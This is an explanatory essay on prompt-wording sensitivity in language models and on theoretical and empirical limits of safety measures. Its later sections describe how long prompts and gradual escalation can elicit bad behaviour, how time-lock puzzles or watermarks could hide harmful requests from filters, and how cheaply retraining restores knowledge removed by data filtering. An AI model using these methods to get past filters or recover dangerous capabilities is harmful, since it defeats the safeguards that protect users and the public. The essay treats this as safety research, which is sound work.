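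Sadrieh's experiments help explain how averages can stay steady while single answers change. In four open-weight models, an average of 54 per cent of the variation in results on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. The same wording could help with one question and hurt with another, and a single template was rarely best or worst for all of them. A company therefore can't make its product reliable just by finding the wording with the highest average score.

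## Why does wording matter so much to a model?

A language model calculates its answer from the tokens in the prompt, so two prompts that mean the same thing to a reader are still different inputs. The calculation doesn't guarantee the same answer for both, and the model has to learn from its training which differences to ignore. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five wordings of one counting instruction drew three different answers from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. One wording produced 14, two produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10.

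### The model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how far its output moves when its input moves. They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near one point by a straight line. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations that the model computes for two equivalent prompts, and y is a possible next token, then:

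log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of y, usually the right answer. The gradient g shows how much that log-probability would change if each activation changed slightly, and h₁ − h₀ is the change in the activations caused by the rewording. So a rewording matters when it moves the activations in a direction that affects the answer. If the straight-line approximation holds, the log-probability can't change by more than the length of g times the length of h₁ − h₀.

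Liu and Chu measured this upper limit in 11 models with at most 4 billion weights. In a Llama model, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An image classifier brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts as the classifier groups similar pictures. But they scaled the classifier's activations to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and its distances can't be compared directly with the Llama model's.

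They didn't compare the formula's predictions with the observed changes for individual prompts. Within a model family, models with a higher limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but this is weak evidence because each family contained only two or three models. A high limit doesn't guarantee a large change. For example, if g is (3, 0) and the activations move by (0, 4), the limit is 12 but the predicted change is zero.

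In a second, more direct experiment, Liu and Chu used a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The log-probability of the right answer differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings of a prompt, a factor of about 12 in probability. When they copied the activations from one prompt into the other three-quarters of the way through the network, the difference fell to 0.73, a factor of about 2. Copying part of one calculation into another should make the results more alike, but the size of the drop suggests that most of the difference passes through these activations. Typing errors usually changed the activations most, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. This fits the Brittlebench results, in which typing errors generally did more damage than clean paraphrases.

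### Why some answers flip and others don't

Whether a rewording changes a model's answer depends on how close the choice was. Suppose a model picks the more likely of two answers, A and B, and a rewording lowers log(p(A) / p(B)) by 0.3. The answer changes from A to B only if that value was between 0 and 0.3 before the rewording.

| | Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
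| Close choice | 0.52 | 0.45 | changes from A to B |
| Confident choice | 0.95 | 0.93 | stays A |

The shift is the same in both rows, but only the close choice flips.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on picking 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. For some models, two similarly worded prompts produced lists with very little in common, even when each prompt gave almost the same list every time. A user who repeats a question and gets the same answer may therefore wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

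### Biases towards particular answers

These shifts come partly from a bias towards certain answers, whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label another as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples moved its accuracy from 54 to 93 per cent.

GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words that were common in its training data. When the prompt contained three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. In a test with 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". On multiple-choice questions, models also favour particular option letters. Sadrieh describes a method called PriDe that estimates this bias by shuffling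 the options on a few questions.

Calibration corrects for such biases. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and measured which label the model preferred anyway. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for the meaningless input:

adjusted score = p(answer | real input) / p(answer | "N/A")

With one prompt, the model rated "N/A" as 61.8 per cent positive. If it rates a real review as 60 per cent positive, dividing each score by the matching score for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the label changes from positive to negative.

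Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and usually made it less variable, with almost no extra computation. It helped little where GPT-3 was already accurate. It also has to be repeated for every prompt, and it corrects only an overall bias toward certain answers, so it can't help when a wording works for some questions but not others.

### Competing wordings and familiar prompts

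A model can also divide its probability between several ways of giving the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is on the list of options, any probability the model gives to "PC" isn't counted, and a wrong option may score highest. Rewording the prompt so that "PC" is the more natural word could then lower the model's score without changing the meaning of its answer. The paper proposes adjusting each option's score for how likely the option was before the model was given the particular question.

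This competition can't explain every error. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it can't change the result if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains, and giving all of it to the second option would raise it only to 0.45.

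Models may also do better with prompts that resemble their training text. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed low perplexity as a sign of familiarity, since only 9 of its 108 prompts appeared word for word in the training data. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a template unrelated to the task had both the highest perplexity and the lowest accuracy on every dataset. One template's perplexity also fell from 24.6 to 13.7 across four datasets while accuracy rose from 57 to 73 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the datasets contained different kinds of text and some may have been easier. The idea that familiarity helps resembles mismatched generalisation in jailbreaks, where safety training covers some forms of a request better than others.

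*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. It identifies attention heads whose output describes the task. When the task is to find antonyms, for example, their output translates into words like "opposite" and "reverse". In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73 per cent of a task's heads were active both when the prompt described the task and when it only gave examples.

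Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly. When the activation was weak, the model could fall back on a loose association. For example, when asked who made the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, it might name the film instead of Dodge. Strengthening the heads corrected some of the wrong answers, so weak activation was a cause of at least those errors. Yang and colleagues mostly studied simple tasks, though, and it isn't clear how much of the sensitivity in longer answers has the same cause.

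### Which wordings are stable?

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for features of stable prompts in 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, for a total of 132,000 variations. One model rewrote the instructions, a second answered them, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also varied less in score between versions (R² = 0.70). The stable, high-scoring instructions used more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast".

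These are correlations, and the researchers' description of the first one as a "scaling law" is too strong. Part of it is arithmetic, because a single failure changes both the average and the standard deviation. If all 11 versions score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one drops to 30, the average falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. Some rewrites also added ambiguity or irrelevant text. Technical terms may also indicate the kind of task, since a programming question often has a more definite answer than a request for a story.

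Xie and colleagues then rewrote prompts to include these features. For programming, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation halved, but the average fell from 79 to 73. The average also fell for health questions, though by less. Some of the new prompts also asked for more than the originals. One changed a request to sort a list into a request to use a particular sorting method, which makes the answers more alike only because it is, in effect, a narrower question.

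### Averaging and consistency training

A company can ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If each wording independently has a 70 per cent chance of producing the right answer, a majority of five will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking once. Running five wordings also costs about five times as much as running one.

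Consistency training tries to build the stability into the model. The developer shows it several wordings of each question and adds a penalty when its predictions differ:

loss = usual loss + λ × disagreement between wordings

Here λ is the weight the developer gives to consistency. Sadrieh tested a version called PPCL on four models. It was the best method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than ordinary training with a single wording. In the Llama models, PPCL made predictions more consistent for wordings used in training, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks with new wordings.

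*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Training on difficult paraphrases of factual questions reduced failures on reworded questions, including those paraphrased by models that had not produced the training data. The two results may be compatible, because Sadrieh changed the task as well as the wording, while *Hallucination-R1* used only factual questions.

### Training on several formats

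Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, converted multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They counted a format as solved if the model answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights.

| Training | Amount of data (multiple choice only = 1) | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
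|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Extra multiple-choice questions | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 1.9 | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 4 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

More multiple-choice practice didn't help the model answer in all four formats, so the improvement came from the variety of formats. But even the best version failed in at least one format on about four-fifths of the questions. The figures in the "at least one format" column are also inflated, since guessing would solve half of the true-or-false questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside set of reasoning tests, full training raised accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any format. A larger model, GLM4-32B, solved 26 per cent in all four formats without this training and 31 per cent with it.

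### Prompt-agnostic models

Training a model on many wordings of the same question has a drawback, because different wordings can push the same weight in opposite directions. In a master's thesis of July 2026, Sadrieh found that this happened to 57 per cent of the weights in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their strength.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first drops the smallest pushes from each wording. For each weight, it then totals the positive and negative pushes separately and averages only those in the direction with the larger total. If three wordings push a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, an ordinary average would move it by about +0.13, whereas Prompt-TIES discards the negative push and moves it by +0.4.

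This method and a close variant nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions in two small models, although the Llama model lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion weights, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights to save computing. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34 to 57 per cent of a model's average score.

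### Why a model can't just ignore wording

Greater stability isn't always an improvement, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent but useless. In one of the examples Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer under every wording.

Making a model stable under rewording is hard because the size of a change in wording doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "The valve is safe to open" reverses its meaning. "Opening the valve poses no danger" shares few words with the original sentence but gives the same advice. A model could become stable by making the gradient in the Taylor formula close to zero, but then it would also fail to respond to "not".

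This has happened with image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested classifiers of handwritten digits that developers had defended against small changes to the image. The defended classifiers also ignored some changes that turned one digit into another, and an attack that exploited this could reduce their true accuracy to that of random guessing.

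*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes conflicting tests of models that control robots from written instructions. In one test, the models largely ignored the instruction, which would make them look stable under rewording. In another, paraphrasing the instruction lowered performance by 22 to 52 percentage points.

Models have trouble with negation even when a rewording keeps the question's meaning the same. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Changing how a question referred to the presence or absence of a finding flipped 25 to 35 per cent of the answers. Changes in sentence structure flipped 10 to 15 per cent, and simple synonyms flipped the fewest.

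A test of reliability should therefore include changes that ought to alter the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) did this with 100 school maths problems and four models. The stronger models coped well with rewording, but all four did poorly when a problem had an impossible premise, such as a baker with 8 loaves selling 12. They calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at noticing when essential information was missing.

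A training method called CoIN brings a model's activations closer together for different wordings of one question and pushes them apart for different questions in the same wording. In Sadrieh's tests, simpler training on several wordings always matched or beat it. CoIN separated the questions well once the model had been shown the right answer, but much less well at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start its reply.

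## Can these failures be ruled out in principle?

The usual methods can't rule out these failures, because they make a bad output less likely without making it impossible. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour a model still has, and that there are models that no fast filter can protect. But these proofs don't show how hard an attack would be, and they matter much less for a model that never learned the dangerous information. There is a positive guarantee against leaks of training data. None of these results concerns sensitivity to prompt wording.

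### What preference training leaves behind

In RLHF, the developer wants answers with high rewards but also wants the model to stay close to its starting point. Let p₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the new probabilities p that maximise:

average reward − b × KL(p, p₀)

The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀, and b controls how heavily training penalises that movement. To find the best p, define:

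p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into:

b × log Z − b × KL(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best choice of p is p\*. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so p\* is above zero wherever p₀ is. The softmax makes p₀ above zero everywhere, so p\* is too.

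Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1, every other answer earns 5 more points of reward, and b is 1. After ideal training, the probability of the harmful answer is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e⁵) ≈ 0.00075

That is about 0.075 per cent, 134 times lower than before. But by the formula for repeated tries, the answer would still have about a 53 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent tries. The same calculation applies to an insult or a memorised phone number.

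Dutt and colleagues state the general version as a theorem. If training multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by a positive number, the total probability of a harmful answer stays positive. The theorem is true, but its conclusion almost restates its assumption, and it doesn't cover systems that set some probabilities to exactly zero, as top-k sampling does. A positive probability can also be too small to matter. If the reward gap in the example were 50 instead of 5, the probability would be about 2 in 10²³, and a billion people making a million requests each would almost certainly never see the harmful answer.

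### Can a long enough prompt bring anything out?

These probabilities are for a single prompt, and an attacker can choose a different one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with the remaining weight 1 − α. Reading a prompt changes these weights, because the prompt is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part are:

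α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities of the prompt s under the bad and good parts. If α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is about 20 times as likely under the bad part as under the good part, the bad part's weight is 14 per cent after four sentences, 77 per cent after five and 98 per cent after six.

The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part:

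(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here ε is how close the behaviour has to be, and β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad part. With β at 3, as in the example, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about six sentences. Training that made the bad part another million times rarer would add fewer than five more.

Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to some common defences and show that these lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't stop the attack. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more. If the system generates n answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs log(n) / β more sentences, which is about two when n is 1,000.

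They also tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part. For one behaviour, their measurements implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the model behave badly, which was close to the observed result. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times smaller for the base model, so the researchers conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

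#### Objections to the assumptions

Any set of probabilities can be split into two parts, so treating the model as a mixture assumes very little by itself. The strong assumption is that the bad part behaves badly after every prompt and that further sentences keep distinguishing it from the good part. A model might have learned to refuse whenever the preceding text looks hostile. If no part of it behaved badly after every prompt, the theorem wouldn't apply.

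The experiment can't show whether real models meet the assumption. As Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, a fine-tuned copy is not a component of the original model, and nobody has a natural way to extract the real components. The theorem also guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, which is much easier to achieve than several pages of correct instructions. And it applies to the model alone, without filters or a company that closes suspicious accounts.

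Still, the theory fits some known jailbreaks. Gradual escalation and long prompts full of invented exchanges in which the model complies both work by building a context where compliance seems the natural continuation. The theory also explains why making a behaviour much rarer may protect a model less than one would expect.

### Are there attacks that no filter can catch?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on what filters outside the model can do. Their main theorem shows that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no prompt filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

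The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for locking a message quickly so that it takes a long time to open. The attacker uses one to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. The proof requires many possible innocent prompts, because otherwise the attacker would have nowhere to hide the request. It also assumes that nobody can find a shortcut for opening the puzzle, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

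If the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, the result extends to much more powerful filters. A further theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It uses watermarks, which are hidden signals in text meant to survive editing. If such a signal can survive a filter's edits, a hidden request can too.

#### Filtering the answers

Filtering outputs is easier than filtering prompts because the filter sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Their theorem covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. They prove that for any model there is another model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second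 model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The paper describes this as a natural setting. Some harm is naturally difficult to judge, but the proof uses an artificial standard of harm, which depends on a puzzle hidden in the wording of the answer. The theorem therefore has little bearing on openly abusive text or plain weapon instructions. If a hidden request got past the prompt filter, the output filter could still block the answer, unless the model disguised that too.

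#### How much this matters in practice

The model in the main proof is designed to find hidden messages and obey them. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. They give the example of thieves who stole more than $60 million in 2016 by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum, a system that runs financial contracts automatically.

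The imbalance behind the proof exists in a milder form in practice. Models can decode some disguised requests that a small filter can't, and attackers already exploit this. But unlike the model in the proof, an ordinary model may lose accuracy when it works with disguised text, as Claude Opus 4 did on science questions.

The theorem also applies only to filters that can't see inside the model, which excludes probes such as the one in Anthropic's newer filters. If a model has to decode a hidden request before obeying it, a probe may be able to detect the request in the model's activations. The proof is therefore a good reason not to rely on a small external filter alone, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that judgement has to be part of the model.

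### A test of the "harm floor"

Dutt and colleagues argue that some harm will always get past filters with limited computing power, and they tried to measure this "harm floor". They gave models computer security prompts and prompts from a public collection of unsafe requests. For each prompt, a filter could query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times before choosing an answer. The table shows the share of the simplest filter's chosen answers that counted as harmful.

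| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The researchers conclude that the rate levels off above zero. That looks plausible for the smallest model but much less so for the largest. The largest model's rate halved between 1 and 16 queries, an average fall of 29 per cent for each fourfold increase, then fell by 25 per cent with the next fourfold increase. Those figures don't show where the decline would stop.

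Their theory doesn't imply a fixed minimum harm rate either. One of their theorems gives a lower limit on the harm rate proportional to d / m, where d measures how complex the harmful category is and m is the number of queries. Doubling the queries halves the limit, so it approaches zero as the filter uses more queries. A filter that blocked every answer would also have a harm rate of zero, so a minimum above zero can exist only if the filter has to let some answers through.

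The measure of harm is another problem. A program counted an answer as harmful if it contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or technical terms for attacks, unless a strong refusal outweighed them. It could therefore flag a legitimate security lesson or miss dangerous advice phrased in unusual words. The simplest filter also used keywords to choose answers, and the most complex one added only pattern checks and a limited self-critique. None of the filters was a classifier trained on thousands of examples, as the ones protecting leading commercial models are. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges and that their floors are not definitive lower bounds. The results show that simple filters leave many suspicious answers, but they are weak evidence about well-defended products.

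### Removing the knowledge instead

A proof that a successful attack exists doesn't show that anyone can afford to find it. The theorems apply equally to a model that costs $58 to jailbreak and one that costs more than $14,000. They also concern whether a model will produce a harmful answer, not whether that answer will be correct. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, a jailbreak may get it to give instructions, but they will probably be wrong. The correct instructions still have some probability in theory, but it can shrink to almost nothing over a long passage.

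*Deep Ignorance*, which filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, is the best-known test of this approach. Its least computationally demanding filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A classifier could then check those documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. This took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

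But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. On a test where each question came with a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. Extra safety training helped, but no defence withstood an attacker who both supplied the text and retrained the model. Supplying the text is a smaller concern than it sounds, because a person who already has the information gains less from the model.

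#### Does it work better in larger models?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model made it as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents made it only as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models.

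Imperfect labels limit any such filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. They instead train the model so that text on a dangerous subject changes only a reserved set of weights, then delete those weights. Some dangerous text that the classifier missed also mainly affects the reserved weights. In models trained on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, though it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

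In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues put each sensitive subject in a separate module that the company can switch on or off. A vaccine laboratory could then use a version with virology while the public used one without it. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training the model on that subject.

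#### How easily can someone put the knowledge back?

Retraining remains the main weakness for open-weight models, and the amount needed varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to about 300 million tokens of retraining. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model relearned biology after 85 to 92 million tokens if its training data had been filtered, and after 13 million if it had only gone through unlearning.

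Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a much lower figure in *DETER*. Their filtered model with a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after only 100,000 tokens. Training a model at regular intervals during pre-training to predict medical text badly raised the figure to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pre-training. The studies define recovery differently, and medicine is probably harder to keep out of ordinary web text than a narrow weapons topic. Even so, the 300 million figure isn't a safe guide to other subjects.

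The computing needed to undo data filtering costs little in any case. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering reduced the larger models' performance more, but retraining restored it for at most about $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given suitable data.

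Most of the protection depends on that condition. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the datasets and tests it relied on cost more than $200,000 to build, and data on real weapons would be harder to assemble. But once one group had retrained an open-weight model, it could share the result with everyone. Removing the knowledge should be more durable in a closed model, because the company controls any retraining. A much more capable model might still work out some of the missing facts from general science, and experiments on models this small can't rule that out.

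### A guarantee against leaks

Differential privacy, which caps the influence of each piece of training data, offers a guarantee that the other defences lack. It holds for every prompt, including unforeseen ones, and for a series of attempts taken together, even if the attacker has the weights.

Suppose a secret ten-digit number appears in one training sequence of a model with the same privacy budget as VaultGemma. A model that had never seen the number could only guess, so its chance of producing it in 1,000 tries would be about one in ten million. Training on the number can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in ten million across all 1,000 tries. In the RLHF example, by contrast, a 0.075 per cent chance on each try became a 53 per cent chance over 1,000 tries.

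The guarantee only ensures that the model is hardly more likely to reveal the number than if the number had not been in its training data. The model could still produce it by chance. The guarantee is also weak for repeated information, so it couldn't prevent a model from learning about a weapon described in hundreds of documents.

Leakage is easier to guarantee against than jailbreaks because it can be defined without judging a text's content. A developer can compare models trained with and without a passage. A similar guarantee against jailbreaks would need a precise rule for which answers are harmful, and that rule would be especially hard to write for dual-use requests.
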